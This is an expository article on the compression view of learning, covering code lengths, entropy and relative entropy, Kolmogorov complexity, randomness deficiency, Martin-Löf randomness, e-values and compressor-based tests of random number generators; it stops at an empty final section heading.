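# Learning as compression relative to a reference distribution

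## Description length and probability

In statistics and machine learning, the compression account explains learning in terms of description length. A learner that has found a regularity in its data can describe the data in fewer bits (zeros and ones) than someone who ignores the regularity, and the number of bits saved measures how much the learner has found. This saving is calculated by comparing the learner's code with a baseline called the reference distribution, a probability distribution that represents data without the regularity. The account draws on information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and on the theory of computation.

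The statistician Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from three strings of 10,000 bits each. They begin like this:

```
repeated     00010001000100010001...
fair coin    01110100110100100110...
biased coin  00011000001010100000...
```

The repeated string is the block 0001 written 2,500 times. Tosses of a fair coin produced the fair-coin string. The biased string contains about four times as many 0s as 1s, as if from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/5.

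The repeated string is easy to shorten. In a language much like Pascal, this program prints it:

```
for i = 1 to 2500; print '0001'; next; halt
```

The program is 43 characters long, or 344 bits at eight bits per character, which is about 3 percent of the length of its output. Printing a string twice as long only requires doubling the number 2500, which adds one binary digit, so the description's length grows with the logarithm of the string's length. By contrast, the shortest program that prints the fair-coin string almost certainly contains the whole string and a print command.

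Chance decided where each 1 fell in the biased string, so no short program is likely to reproduce it exactly, but it has a regularity that the fair-coin string lacks. A code can exploit that regularity by giving short descriptions to strings with few 1s and long descriptions to the rest. How much such a code can shorten the description depends on a correspondence between codes and probabilities.

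### Codes as probability distributions

A code gives every possible item a codeword of 0s and 1s. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. For the symbols a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, so a reader can decode any message from left to right without commas between the codewords. The codewords 0, 10 and 01 do not form a prefix code, because 0 is the beginning of 01, and the message 010 could mean either ab or ca. We can consider only prefix codes because only codeword lengths matter here, and any code whose messages can always be decoded unambiguously has a prefix code with the same lengths.

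Kraft's inequality, a result of L. G. Kraft, sets the exact limit on how short the codewords can be. Write L(x) for the length of the codeword for x. A prefix code with these lengths exists if and only if

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all items x. One half of this is easy to see. Flip a fair coin over and over and write down the results. The chance that the sequence opens with one particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). It cannot open with two different codewords, since neither is the beginning of the other, and the chances of events that exclude one another add up to at most 1. In effect the inequality is a budget: a one-bit codeword takes half of it and a two-bit codeword a quarter. Lengths of 1, 2 and 2 use it up exactly, and lengths of 1, 1 and 2 overrun it, so no prefix code has them. Once the budget is gone, anyone who wants to shorten some descriptions has to lengthen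 others.

By Kraft's inequality, the values 2^(−L(x)) for a prefix code add up to at most 1, so we can treat them as a probability distribution Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), in which items with shorter codewords are more probable. (If the sum is less than 1, we can assign the missing probability to an outcome that never occurs.) Conversely, for any distribution Q there is a prefix code with codeword lengths −log₂ Q(x), rounded up to whole numbers, because these lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. An item of probability 1/8, for example, gets 3 bits. Rounding adds less than one bit per codeword, and a code that treats all 10,000 flips as a single item is rounded only once. Grünwald ignores the rounding and defines the code length of x as −log₂ Q(x).

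Every way of writing data down corresponds to a probability distribution, but using a code does not require believing that its distribution produced the data. Even copying out a 10,000-bit string bit by bit amounts to using the code for a fair coin. The fair coin gives each of the 2^10,000 possible strings the same probability, 2^(−10,000), and hence a code length of 10,000 bits.

The biased string has 2,000 1s and 8,000 0s. If the code assumes a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/5, each 1 takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and each 0 takes log₂ (5/4), or about 0.32 bits. The whole string then takes 7,219 bits, roughly 0.72 per flip, which is 2,781 bits fewer than the literal copy.

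Grünwald's calculation assumes that the approximate share of 1s is known before the string arrives. If 21 percent of the symbols are 1s instead of the expected 20 percent, the code needs 200 more bits, and at about 34 percent it saves nothing. But the share doesn't have to be known in advance. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) describes a code that first states how often each symbol occurs and then gives the string's position in an ordered list of all strings with those counts. For the biased string, the count of 1s takes 14 bits. Fewer than 2^7,213 strings of this length have exactly 2,000 1s, so the position takes 7,213 bits. The total is 7,227 bits, only 8 more than when the share is known in advance.

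A code length is informative only if the designer chooses the code before seeing the data. Someone who has already seen the string can design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for that string, and then claim a one-bit description.

### Entropy and relative entropy

Suppose that a source emits items according to a distribution S, and that the receiver uses the code that corresponds to S. The average code length is then

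H(S) = Σ S(x) log₂ (1/S(x)).

Shannon named this quantity the entropy of S. By his noiseless coding theorem, no prefix code has an average length below the entropy, and the best one comes within one bit of it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, and the one-in-five coin has 0.72.

With the code of some other distribution Q the average becomes Σ S(x) log₂ (1/Q(x)). This is never smaller than the entropy, and it equals the entropy only when Q and S are the same distribution, a fact that goes by the name of Gibbs' inequality or the information inequality. The excess is the relative entropy, or KL divergence:

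D(S‖Q) = Σ S(x) log₂ (S(x)/Q(x)).

It is the expected number of extra bits for coding data from S with the code of Q. The two coins give an example, with the average cost of 10,000 flips in bits:

| Source of the flips | Fair coin's code | One-in-five coin's code |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10,000 | 13,219 |
| One-in-five coin | 10,000 | 7,219 |

Coding 10,000 flips of the biased coin with the fair coin's code takes 2,781 extra bits, a relative entropy of 0.278 bits per flip. Coding the same number of fair flips with the biased coin's code takes 3,219 extra bits, or 0.322 per flip. Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on which distribution is the source and which supplies the code.

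All these figures are averages, whereas a learner has one particular set of data to describe. The difference hardly matters for long runs of independent flips, because the law of large numbers makes the actual number of bits per flip approach the average. The worse code's total excess length therefore grows in proportion to the number of flips.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source, and it can be a poor guide to a single string. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) consider a source that emits all strings of n bits with equal probability. The best code for that source uses n bits for a string of n zeros, although "n zeros" describes the string completely and takes only about log₂ n bits. Andrei Kolmogorov had a related complaint, quoted in Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. He found the probabilistic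 definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how to apply it to a novel, or to the translation of a novel relative to the original.

His alternative, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, requires no source. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, when run on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can imitate every other computer. In the version that matters most for learning, the valid programs form a prefix code. An older "plain" version, which Shen (2015) writes as C in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, does not have this requirement. For strings of n bits, the two versions differ by at most a term of order log n.

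K captures any regularity that a program can express, statistical or not. The digits of π look random, but a short program computes them, so the first n binary digits have complexity of order log n, like the repeated string.

A program may also receive another string y as input. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the smallest number of bits that a program needs to print x with that help. Shen explains it as the length of the shortest message from which a friend who already has y can recover x. Kolmogorov's example is a translated novel, which takes fewer bits to describe to a reader who has the original. Having y never lengthens the shortest description of x by more than a constant number of bits, because a program can ignore y. When y is a reference distribution, the randomness deficiency of x is its code length under that distribution minus K(x | y). This difference is the ideal saving.

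The definition depends on a choice of computer, which looks like a serious weakness. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal computers there is a constant c such that the complexities K₁ and K₂ they define satisfy

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. The proof takes a few lines. Write an interpreter, a program for the first computer that runs programs meant for the second. Put it in front of the second computer's shortest program for x, and the result is a program for x on the first. So K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument with the computers exchanged gives the other bound.

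The theorem does not limit the size of c. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov as expecting that reasonable choices of computer would give lengths that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, a difference that would be negligible for the text of *War and Peace*. If he was right, changing the computer would not change the order of the three 10,000-bit strings, but it could reverse any conclusion about a data set of a few hundred bits. Grünwald lists this dependence on the programming language as one of two reasons why K, as it stands, is not a practical method of inference.

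### Most strings have no shorter description

Even a cleverer language is unlikely to shorten the fair-coin string by much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−k) − 1 binary strings shorter than n − k bits that could serve as descriptions, and each description stands for at most one string. The share of n-bit strings that any given code can shorten by more than k bits is therefore below 2^(−k). Fewer than 1 percent of strings can be shortened by more than 7 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

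The argument doesn't depend on computers, so it applies to any code fixed in advance. A fair coin makes all strings of the same length equally probable, so these shares are also the probabilities that its tosses produce a string the code can shorten. Shen gives the example of a program whose maker promises to compress every sufficiently long file to at most 90 percent of its size. The program can't do this because there are too few short files to give each long file a different compressed version.

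### Why no program computes K

Grünwald's other reason is that K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. If such a program existed, one could build it into a search program that takes a number m, goes through all strings in order, and outputs the first whose complexity is at least m. The search program has a fixed length of c bits, and stating m in a prefix code takes about 2 log₂ m more, so the output string has a description of about c + 2 log₂ m bits. For large m this is less than m, which contradicts the string's complexity being at least m. This argument formalizes the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be defined in a dozen English words" defines that number in a dozen English words.

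One can still approach K(x) from above by running all candidate programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to know when. A shorter program that is still running may yet stop and output x, or it may run forever. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) traces this obstacle to the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will ever stop. An ordinary compression program such as gzip quickly gives a cruder upper bound, which is the length of the compressed file plus the constant length of the decompressor.

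When data do come from a source, their average complexity is close to the source's entropy. By a theorem reported in Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), the average of K(x) over data from a source S exceeds the entropy H(S) by at most K(S) plus a constant, where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution S. For n flips of a coin with a simple bias, the excess is on the order of log n, so the biased string typically has a complexity close to 0.72 bits per flip, the same figure as for the coin's own code. For any computable source, the code made of shortest programs is nearly as good on average as the best code, and using it doesn't require knowing the source.

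### From coding to learning

Ray Solomonoff, a former student of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, was interested in learning from the start. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer produce it. This idea led to what is now called the universal distribution. Kolmogorov arrived at the same notion of complexity independently, by asking how much information a single object contains. His 1965 paper, published in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), presented the algorithmic definition alongside a combinatorial and a probabilistic one. Gregory Chaitin also worked independently and began publishing his version in 1966. In 1968, Chris Wallace and David Boulton began choosing between statistical models by the length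 of the message that states both the model and the data. According to Grünwald, Wallace did not know of Kolmogorov complexity at the time. Jorma Rissanen knew Kolmogorov's paper, and his 1978 minimum description length principle replaced the universal computer with narrower codes whose lengths a statistician can calculate.

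## Departure from a reference distribution

A fair coin gives every sequence of 1,000 flips the same probability, 2^(−1,000). A run of 1,000 heads is therefore as probable as any particular mixture of heads and tails, yet anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin was unfair. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace discussed this puzzle in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814. Some philosophers thought that twenty heads in a row were harder to throw than an irregular mixture. Laplace replied that this would require earlier throws to influence later ones, which they do not.

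Laplace thought that people sort outcomes into classes and find an outcome extraordinary when its class is very small. Regular sequences are surprising because there are far fewer of them than irregular ones. Drawing the one white ball from among 999,999 black ones is surprising, while drawing ball number 475813 from an urn of a million numbered balls is not, although the two draws are equally probable. He also compared explanations. If letters on a table spell "Constantinople", we conclude that somebody arranged them, because a person is far more likely than chance to produce that word. If no language contained the word, we would suspect nothing.

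The first idea has a gap because every sequence belongs to a class containing only itself. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, quote the computer scientist Peter Gács on what Laplace left out. The classes have to be simple, and the claim that regular outcomes are few needs a definition of "regular" and a proof. Description length provides both. An outcome is regular if it has a short description, and few outcomes are regular because there are few short descriptions.

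### The saving

Let P be the reference distribution, Q the learner's code and x the data. The saving is the code length of x under P minus its code length under Q:

saving = −log₂ P(x) − (−log₂ Q(x)) = log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)).

Suppose that before any flips, a learner adopts the following code. If all 1,000 flips agree, the message is a 1 followed by one bit for the face. Otherwise, the message is a 0 followed by the flips themselves. A run of 1,000 heads then takes 2 bits instead of 1,000, a saving of 998. A mixed sequence takes 1,001 bits, so its saving is −1. The fair coin's code gives every sequence 1,000 bits, so the difference between the two savings comes entirely from Q.

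The last form of the equation expresses Laplace's comparison of explanations. A saving of s bits means the data are 2^s times as probable under Q as under P. Statisticians would call P the null hypothesis, Q the alternative, and the saving a log-likelihood ratio.

P and Q are easy to confuse because both are probability distributions over the same data and either can serve as a code. P is the baseline, so a learner that uses P as its own code saves zero bits on any data and counts as having found nothing. Nobody needs to believe that P produced the data. Q represents what the learner has found or assumed, and only Q improves as the learner does.

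Suppose a casino assumes that a coin is fair, so it doubles any stake on the correct face and keeps any stake on the other. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each flip, divides all her money between heads and tails in the proportions that Q gives for that flip. If Q gave probability q to the face that comes up, her capital is multiplied by 2q. After a sequence x of n flips, she has 2^n × Q(x) dollars, which equals Q(x)/P(x), where P is the fair-coin distribution. Her money doubles for each bit that coding x with Q saves over coding it with P. Bienvenu and Shen note that the same ratio gives her capital when the organisers of the game declare some other distribution P and pay fair odds for it. The casino chooses P and the gambler chooses Q, but the coin need not follow either.

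### A thousand flips with 700 heads

String A, a sequence of 1,000 flips with 700 heads in no particular order, is a less extreme case than the run of heads. A learner can again describe the string by giving the number of heads and then its position among all strings of the same length with that many heads.

There are 1,001 possible counts, from 0 to 1,000, so stating the count takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The number of strings with exactly 700 heads is 1,000!/(700! × 300!), or about 2^876, so stating the string's position among them takes about 876 bits. The total is about 886 bits, which is 114 fewer than the fair coin's 1,000. In the casino, a gambler who bet according to this code would turn one dollar into about 2 × 10^34 dollars.

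About 2^876 of the 2^1,000 possible strings have exactly 700 heads, so a fair coin produces that count with probability of about 2^(−124). The 114-bit saving is these 124 bits of improbability minus the 10 bits needed to state the count. The same subtraction works for any other count. Exactly 500 heads, the most probable outcome for a fair coin, has a probability of about 1/40, or 5.3 bits of improbability, so the code takes about 5 bits more than a literal copy. The code is shorter than a literal copy only at 541 heads or more, or at 459 or fewer, so the small imbalances that fair coins routinely produce give no saving.

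The count code saves bits only when heads and tails are unbalanced. The alternating sequence has exactly 500 heads, so the code saves nothing on it, even though a short program can print it. The saving therefore depends on which regularities the learner's code can express, which raises the question of how large the saving could be with the best possible code.

### Randomness deficiency

The best possible code for a single string is its shortest program. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, define the randomness deficiency of x relative to P as

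d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

where K(x|P) is the conditional complexity of x given P. The deficiency is never below zero by more than a constant. Given P, a short program can construct the code that corresponds to P and decode x from its codeword, so K(x|P) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant.

For n flips of a fair coin, −log₂ P(x) is n, and being given P amounts to being given n. The definition then becomes

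d(x|P) = n − K(x|n).

For the run of 1,000 heads, the program only has to print n heads, so its length is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The deficiency is therefore 1,000 bits minus that constant. For most sequences, K(x|n) is close to n, so the deficiency is close to zero.

The deficiency also shows what is wrong with a code that somebody designs after seeing the data. Take any computable code Q. One way to describe x is to describe Q first and then give the codeword for x, so K(x|P) is at most K(Q|P) − log₂ Q(x) plus a constant. Rearranging gives

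saving ≤ d(x|P) + K(Q|P) + constant.

A code that uses one bit to stand for an irregular string of 1,000 coin flips saves 999 bits on that string, but describing the code takes about 1,000 bits because the description has to contain the string. For any data, a code with a short description can't save much more than the deficiency.

String A has a deficiency close to 114 bits if its heads really are in no order. The count code shows that the deficiency can't be much lower, and it can't be much higher either. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Vitányi and Li, considers particles distributed among cells with at most one in each, which is mathematically the same as heads distributed among flips. For most arrangements, no program that is given the number of cells and the number of particles can do better than stating the position in the list, up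 to a constant. The 876 bits for the position are then nearly incompressible. A shorter program could save at most a few bits on the count, which only takes 10.

Authors differ on the details of the definition. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, Kolmogorov first proposed n minus the plain complexity of x, without giving the program n. According to a recollection printed by Bienvenu and Shen, Martin-Löf suggested the conditional form, in which the program is given n. Nannen's *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) also gives the program the complexity of the distribution. For fair coins, switching between plain and prefix complexity, or between giving and withholding n, changes the deficiency d by at most an amount of order log d, so it can't make a large deficiency small.

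The constants matter more for short strings. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that 1001011100 is objectively more random than 0101010101. That is doubtful for ten-bit strings, because changing the universal computer can change a string's complexity by far more than ten bits. The comparison is safe for long strings, where one keeps alternating and the other continues without a pattern.

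### The expected saving

So far the data have been one fixed string. Suppose now that a source R produces them. R may differ from both the baseline P and the learner's code Q. The average saving over data from R is

Σ R(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)).

Inside the logarithm, Q(x)/P(x) equals R(x)/P(x) divided by R(x)/Q(x). The logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, so the average is

Σ R(x) log₂ (R(x)/P(x)) − Σ R(x) log₂ (R(x)/Q(x)) = D(R‖P) − D(R‖Q).

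The first term is the relative entropy between the source R and the baseline P, which the learner can't change. The second is the relative entropy between the source and the learner's code Q, which is the expected number of extra bits the learner uses because its code doesn't match the source. Since relative entropy is never negative, the expected saving is at most D(R‖P), and the learner reaches that maximum only when Q equals R.

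Take 1,000 flips of a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.7, with the fair coin as the baseline. D(R‖P) is then 119 bits. The outcome depends on the learner's code as follows:

| Learner's code Q | Bits lost, D(R‖Q) | Expected saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with 70% heads | 0 | 119 |
| Count of heads, then position | 4 | 115 |
| Coin with 60% heads | 31 | 88 |
| Fair coin | 119 | 0 |
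| Coin with 90% heads | 222 | −103 |

The count code loses only 4 bits, although it contains no assumption about the coin's bias. The code for 90 percent heads has the right direction of bias but is much worse than the code for a fair coin, because it uses 3.3 bits for each tail and about 300 of the flips are tails.

A zero saving is therefore ambiguous. The source may match the baseline, but a learner that assumes about 86 percent heads also saves nothing on average from this coin, even though the source is 119 bits away from the baseline. When the source matches the baseline, the formula gives −D(P‖Q), so a code based on any distribution other than P loses bits on average, and large savings are very rare.

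The choice of baseline P does not affect a comparison between two learners on the same data. If their codes are Q₁ and Q₂, the difference between their savings is log₂ (Q₁(x)/Q₂(x)), which does not contain P. The average code length, which is the entropy of the source R plus D(R‖Q), does not contain P either. A learner can therefore improve its code without a baseline, but a baseline is needed to measure how much it has learned in total.

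Betting on horses follows the same formula. The bookmaker's odds imply a probability for each horse, and so does the way the gambler divides her money. If the bookmaker takes no margin, the gambler's expected number of doublings per race is the relative entropy from the true probabilities to the bookmaker's, minus the relative entropy from the true probabilities to her own. She can therefore know a lot about horses and still lose money if the bookmaker knows more. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019) extends this result to a family of utility functions that includes the doubling rate as a limiting case. The extended formula replaces relative entropy with other divergences but still has one term for the bookmaker's estimate and one for the gambler's.

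### Random sequences

A sequence with a small deficiency shows no sign of departing from P. Mathematicians tried to define random sequences directly before anyone had defined complexity. Bienvenu and Shen trace these attempts. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that in an infinite random sequence of coin flips, the share of heads approaches a limit, and that the limit stays the same in any subsequence chosen by a rule that selects each flip without looking at it. This excludes the alternating sequence, because selecting every second flip gives only heads or only tails.

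If every selection rule is allowed, however, no sequence in which heads and tails both have nonzero limiting frequencies qualifies, because one of the rules selects exactly the positions where that sequence has heads. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that qualifying sequences do exist for any countable family of rules, and in 1940 Alonzo Church chose the rules that a computer program can carry out. But Jean Ville had already found that selection rules are too weak. For any countable family of them, some sequence satisfies von Mises's conditions but never has more heads than tails in any initial segment. A gambler who can vary her stakes can make unlimited money from such a sequence without going into debt.

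Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of a random sequence starts from the laws of probability, each of which holds for every sequence outside some set of probability zero. One example is the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in fair coin flips approaches one half. No sequence satisfies every such law, so a random sequence can't be defined as one that does. For any sequence α, a fair coin produces exactly α with probability zero, so "the sequence differs from α" is a law of probability that α violates.

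Martin-Löf kept only the laws whose exceptions an algorithm can confine to a set of arbitrarily small probability. Given any ε > 0, the algorithm must list finite strings such that every exceptional sequence begins with one of them, while a sequence of fair coin flips does so with probability at most ε. A sequence is random in his sense if it is not an exception to any of these laws.

The binary digits of π fail Martin-Löf's test for randomness, because for any m a program can compute and list their first m digits, and fair flips begin with that string with probability only 2^(−m). This method doesn't work against a sequence that no program can compute. The sequences that fail any one test have probability zero. Each test is an algorithm, and there are only countably many algorithms, so the sequences that fail at least one test also have probability zero, and a fair coin produces a random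 sequence with probability one. Martin-Löf also proved that the set of sequences failing one particular test contains all the other such sets, so that single universal test is enough.

### Why incompressible strings pass the tests

A Martin-Löf test for finite strings gives each string a score. At most a fraction 2^(−m) of the strings of each length may score m or more, and a program must be able to list the strings that reach a given score. Vitányi and Li give the example of a test that counts the 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and so on before the first 0 in those positions. A string of fair coin flips scores m or more with probability 2^(−m).

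Suppose a string of n bits scores m on some test. At most 2^(n−m) strings of that length score as high, and a program can list them. The string's position in the list takes n − m bits, and the rest of the program has a constant length that depends on the test. The string therefore has a description about m bits shorter than itself, and its deficiency is at least m minus a constant. Any regularity that a computable test can detect shortens the description in this way, including regularities nobody has thought to test for. Conversely, the deficiency is itself such a test, up to a constant, because there are few short programs. The class of high-scoring strings is both small and simple, as Gács's correction of Laplace requires.

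The match also holds for infinite sequences. By a theorem of Claus-Peter Schnorr and Gregory Chaitin, a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have prefix complexity of at least n − c. The shortest program for those bits is therefore at most c bits shorter than the n-bit code based on the fair coin.

The theorem needs prefix complexity because no infinite sequence satisfies the condition with plain complexity. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show why. For any sequence, the first k bits with a 1 in front form a binary number n. Bits k + 1 to n, plus one extra bit to settle an ambiguity, are enough to describe the first n bits, because the length of this description determines n, and n determines the missing k bits. So the plain complexity of the first n bits falls about log₂ n bits below n for infinitely many n. This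 method doesn't work for a prefix program because the program has to indicate its own end.

Schnorr also proved that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if and only if no gambler can win unlimited money betting on it with a strategy whose capital a program can approximate from below. But he saw no good reason to admit strategies whose capital can be approximated only from below and not from above, so he proposed a weaker definition with stricter computability conditions on the tests. More sequences count as random under his definition than under Martin-Löf's, so whether a sequence counts as random still depends on which tests one allows.

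Whichever definition we use, randomness has to be relative to a distribution. Typical flips of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time are random relative to that coin, but their randomness deficiency relative to a fair coin grows by about 0.12 bits per flip.

A short program for a finite string proves that the string's deficiency is large, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the deficiency is small, because K is uncomputable. In the words of *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), randomness "can only be refuted, cannot be confirmed". If a learner saves 114 bits on string A with a simple code, the string's deficiency relative to the fair coin is at least about 114 bits.

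## What a shorter description proves

A saving of 114 bits on 1,000 coin flips looks like strong evidence against a fair coin. How strong depends on how often a fair coin would produce flips that the same code shortens by at least 114 bits. We can answer this question for any reference distribution P with a two-line proof.

Suppose that P really does produce the data. The saving is log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)), so 2^saving is Q(x)/P(x), and its average is

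Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) ≤ 1,

where the last step is Kraft's inequality. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches the value c with probability at most 1/c, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Setting c = 2^k gives

P(saving ≥ k) ≤ 2^(−k).

Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this the no-hypercompression inequality. It holds for every P and Q and for any amount of data, provided the learner chooses Q before seeing the data.

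For a saving of 114 bits, the bound is about 5 × 10^(−35). The code that states the number of heads and then the position saves that much only when there are at least 700 heads or at most 300. A fair coin produces such a count with probability about 2 × 10^(−37), so the bound is conservative, overstating the probability by a factor of nearly 300.

### Paying for the choice of code

The proof uses the same Q for every x. If the learner picks Q after seeing x, the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. For example, a learner might always use the coin that best fits the flips. With two flips, HH gets probability 1 from a coin that always lands on heads, and TT gets probability 1 from a coin that always lands on tails. HT and TH each get 1/4 from a fair coin, which fits them best, so the total is 2.5. With 1,000 flips the total is about 40, so 2^saving averages about 40 instead of at most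 1 when the coin is fair. This learner also never reports a loss, because the fair coin is among the candidates.

The problem grows with the number of candidate distributions. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which the set of candidates includes, for any possible data, a distribution that gives those data probability 1. Ryabko's *Calibrating random number generator tests* (2021) concludes that nobody can therefore test a fair coin against the alternative "anything but a fair coin", because whatever the fair coin produces, some other distribution would have produced it with probability 1.

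A learner who chooses a code after seeing the data can still use the bound by counting the bits needed to name that code. Before seeing the data, the learner lists the candidate codes Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to at most 1. Each description then starts by naming its code, which takes log₂(1/wᵢ) bits for code Qᵢ. The full descriptions again satisfy Kraft's inequality, so the bound holds for the saving that remains after subtracting these bits. Naming one of a million equally weighted codes takes about 20 bits, so a learner who found the 114-bit saving that way would still have about 94 bits left.

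The list of codes can even be infinite. For a series of randomness tests, Ryabko suggests giving test number i the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The first test then adds 1 bit to the description length, the tenth adds 6.8 and the thousandth about 20. The number of bits to add depends on all the codes the learner was prepared to try, so somebody who tries a thousand codes and reports only the best one has left those bits out.

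### Savings as winnings

In the casino, 2^saving was the capital of a gambler who started with one dollar. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) defines an e-value as the observed value of any non-negative quantity E whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The paper also interprets E as the payout of a one-dollar ticket that offers no expected gain if the null hypothesis is true.

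By Markov's inequality, E reaches 20 with probability at most 5 percent under the null hypothesis. The usual 5 percent significance level therefore corresponds to a saving of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. This bound is conservative, so it requires stronger evidence than the standard test. With 1,000 flips, the count code saves 4.3 bits only at 556 or more heads (or 444 or fewer), whereas the standard test rejects a fair coin from 532 heads. A better choice of Q narrows the gap. For the mean of n normally distributed measurements with standard deviation 1, the standard test rejects a mean of zero when the observed mean is 1.96/√n away from it. Grünwald and colleagues construct an e-value that requires a distance of at most about 2.72/√n.

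In return, e-values let a researcher look at the first results before deciding whether to collect more data. Suppose she tests 1,000 flips at the 5 percent level and, if the result isn't significant, adds another 1,000 and tests all 2,000 at the same level. With an ordinary test, this procedure wrongly rejects a fair coin about 8 percent of the time. With e-values, she multiplies the results of the two batches, or equivalently adds the bits saved. If the first batch saves 10 bits and the second loses 3, the evidence is 7 bits, or 128 to 1. The 5 percent guarantee still holds, because a gambler who reinvests her winnings in another fair bet doesn't expect to gain, whatever her reason for continuing.

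The significance level can also be chosen after seeing the data. In *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values*, Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025) point out that a researcher who observes an e-value of e may reject the null hypothesis at level 1/e and still keep a form of error control. If we give each false rejection at level α a penalty of 1/α, the penalty never exceeds the e-value, so its average is at most 1. An ordinary p-value, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, does not give this guarantee.

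All this assumes a single distribution P, but the baseline is often a whole family, such as "independent flips of a coin with some fixed bias". A saving relative to the fair coin is no evidence against that family. One safe procedure is to compare Q with whichever coin gives the data the shortest code length, because choosing the coin after seeing the data can only reduce the saving. The 1,000 flips with 700 heads take about 881 bits with the code for a 70 percent coin and 886 with the count code, so they refute the fair coin but not the whole family. The alternating sequence takes 1,000 bits under the best coin, but a short program prints it, so it refutes every coin in the family.

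Grünwald and colleagues also give a sharper procedure. For any Q, they find the weighted average of the family's members that is closest to Q in relative entropy, and use that average as the baseline. The error bound then holds no matter which member produced the data.

### Testing random number generators with file compressors

The inequality lets any compression program serve as a test of randomness. Ryabko and Monarev, in *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing*, reject the hypothesis that a file consists of fair coin flips if the program shortens it by at least log₂ (1/α) + 1 bits, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The extra bit is needed because a compressor's outputs need not form a prefix code, which would have at most 2^m codewords of m bits or fewer. Without that restriction, the number of possible outputs that short can be nearly 2^(m+1). For a risk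 of 1 percent, the threshold is just under 8 bits, so any shrinkage is enough to reject the hypothesis when file sizes are measured in whole bytes.

Ryabko and Monarev tried this on RANDU, a random number generator already known to be poor. RANDU multiplies the previous number by 65,539 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^31. They took the leading eight bits of each number. For comparison, they used files from a well-regarded collection of random bits. The table shows, for some of the tests, how many files out of 100 each test rejected.

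| Test | RANDU, 50,000 bits | RANDU, 100,000 bits | RANDU, 500,000 bits | RANDU, 5 million bits | Good bits, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAR compressor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ARJ compressor | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Book stack | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Share of 1s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ryabko and Monarev's book stack test cuts the file into words of equal length and keeps all possible words in a stack. Each time a word occurs, it moves to the top, like a book that somebody has just used. Frequent words therefore stay near the top, and the test counts how often the next word comes from there. Ryabko and Monarev tuned the word length on separate data, which is another way to avoid a penalty for choosing it.

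The two compressors did well for programs not designed for this purpose. Most of the standard tests in the comparison, including the share of 1s, rejected hardly any RANDU files even at 5 million bits. Another standard test, approximate entropy, rejected all 100 of the longest RANDU files, but also 89 of the 100 good ones. A compressor can't be expected to wrongly reject so many good files, because the counting argument limits any compressor's false alarms.

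But a compressor can miss most of the redundancy in a file. A few lines of code and a starting number reproduce any RANDU file, so nearly all of a 100,000-bit file is redundant, yet RAR and ARJ didn't save a byte on any of the RANDU files. Ryabko and Monarev also construct sources whose redundancy is deliberately hard to detect. In the simplest one, each bit repeats the previous bit with probability 1/5. Half of the bits are 1s in the long run, so a code based on the share of 1s saves nothing, while a code that uses the previous bit saves 0.28 bits per bit. For any length s, there are similar sources in which all words of the same length are equally frequent up to s bits, so only longer words reveal the redundancy.

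### What a saving leaves open

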